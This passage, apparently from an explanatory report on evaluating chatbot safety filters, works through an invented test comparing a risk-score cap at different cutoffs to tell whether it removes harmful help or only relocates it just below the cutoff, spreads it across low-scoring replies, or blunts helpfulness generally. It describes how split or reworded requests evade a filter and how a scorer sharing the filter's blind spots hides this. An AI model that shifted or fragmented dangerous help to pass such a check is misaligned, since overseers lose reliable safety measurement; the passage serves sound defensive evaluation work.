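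### One test that covers all three questions

The following example combines these methods, using invented numbers. A company tests its chatbot with the cap off, with a cutoff of 0.8 and with a cutoff of 0.6, using 200,000 conversations in each condition. All three conditions use the same opening requests, each worded several ways. A program plays the user and may reword or split up a request after a refusal. No real user sees the replies, so the company can safely switch the cap off. If the cap acts during training, the company needs three models that differ only in the cutoff.

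For each conversation, the company records the highest risk score of any reply that reached the simulated user. A held-out scorer then classifies the whole conversation by whether the user obtained dangerous help. The table shows what the results per 10,000 conversations would be if the cap had only one kind of effect. The cutoff is 0.8 except in the one row that lists a different cutoff.

| Measure | Cap off | Removal | Relocation | Substitution | General shift |
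|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score above 0.8 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest score 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| Harmful according to the held-out scorer | 25 | 9 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Of these, highest score 0.7 to 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 3 |
| Of these, highest score below 0.7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 19 | 2 |
| Highest score 0.5 to 0.6, with the cutoff at 0.6 | 35 | 35 | 117 | 35 | 20 |
| Helpfulness of ordinary replies, out of 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 74 |

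The top row is the same whatever the cap did. In the removal column, 16 harmful conversations are gone and nothing else has changed. Under relocation, those 16 are in the range just below the cutoff. Under substitution, they are further down, because no single reply scores highly. A general shift gives the lowest count of harmful conversations, but it also makes answers to everyone else less helpful.

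The lower cutoff tests whether the cap causes the scores to pile up. If it does, the pile should move with the cutoff, as the number of attempts did when the bank changed its minimum rating. Blomquist and colleagues similarly argue, in an early version of their paper, that comparing several tax schedules can reveal how strongly people respond to taxes, provided that their preferences stay the same. The size of the new pile also shows how far a reply's score can move. Without the cap, 82 conversations in 10,000 have a highest score above the new cutoff of 0.6, and 32 of those are between 0.6 and 0.7. If all 82 move into the range from 0.5 to 0.6, that range contains 117 conversations. If only the 32 within 0.1 of the cutoff can move, it contains 67.

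Real results will probably be mixed. Suppose that, with the cutoff at 0.8, 38 conversations score between 0.7 and 0.8, of which 12 are harmful, and another 5 harmful ones score below 0.7. The total number of harmful conversations has fallen from 25 to 17. Of the 16 that were above the cutoff, the cap has removed 8, while 6 have moved to just below it and 2 have moved below 0.7, where the scorer fails to detect them. These are net figures, since the cap may have made some conversations safer and others more dangerous.

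People need to check the held-out scorer's scores, because if it has the same blind spots as the filter, relocated danger will look like removed danger. They can read every conversation that scores above 0.5, which is about 2,300 of the 200,000 with the cap off. Substitution takes more reading to detect, because the harmful conversations are among those with low scores. In a random sample of 10,000 low-scoring conversations, the readers would find about 3 harmful ones without substitution and up to 19 with it, which is enough to tell the two apart. The company should also repeat the test some months after launch with requests from recent users, who will have had time to learn what the filter lets through.
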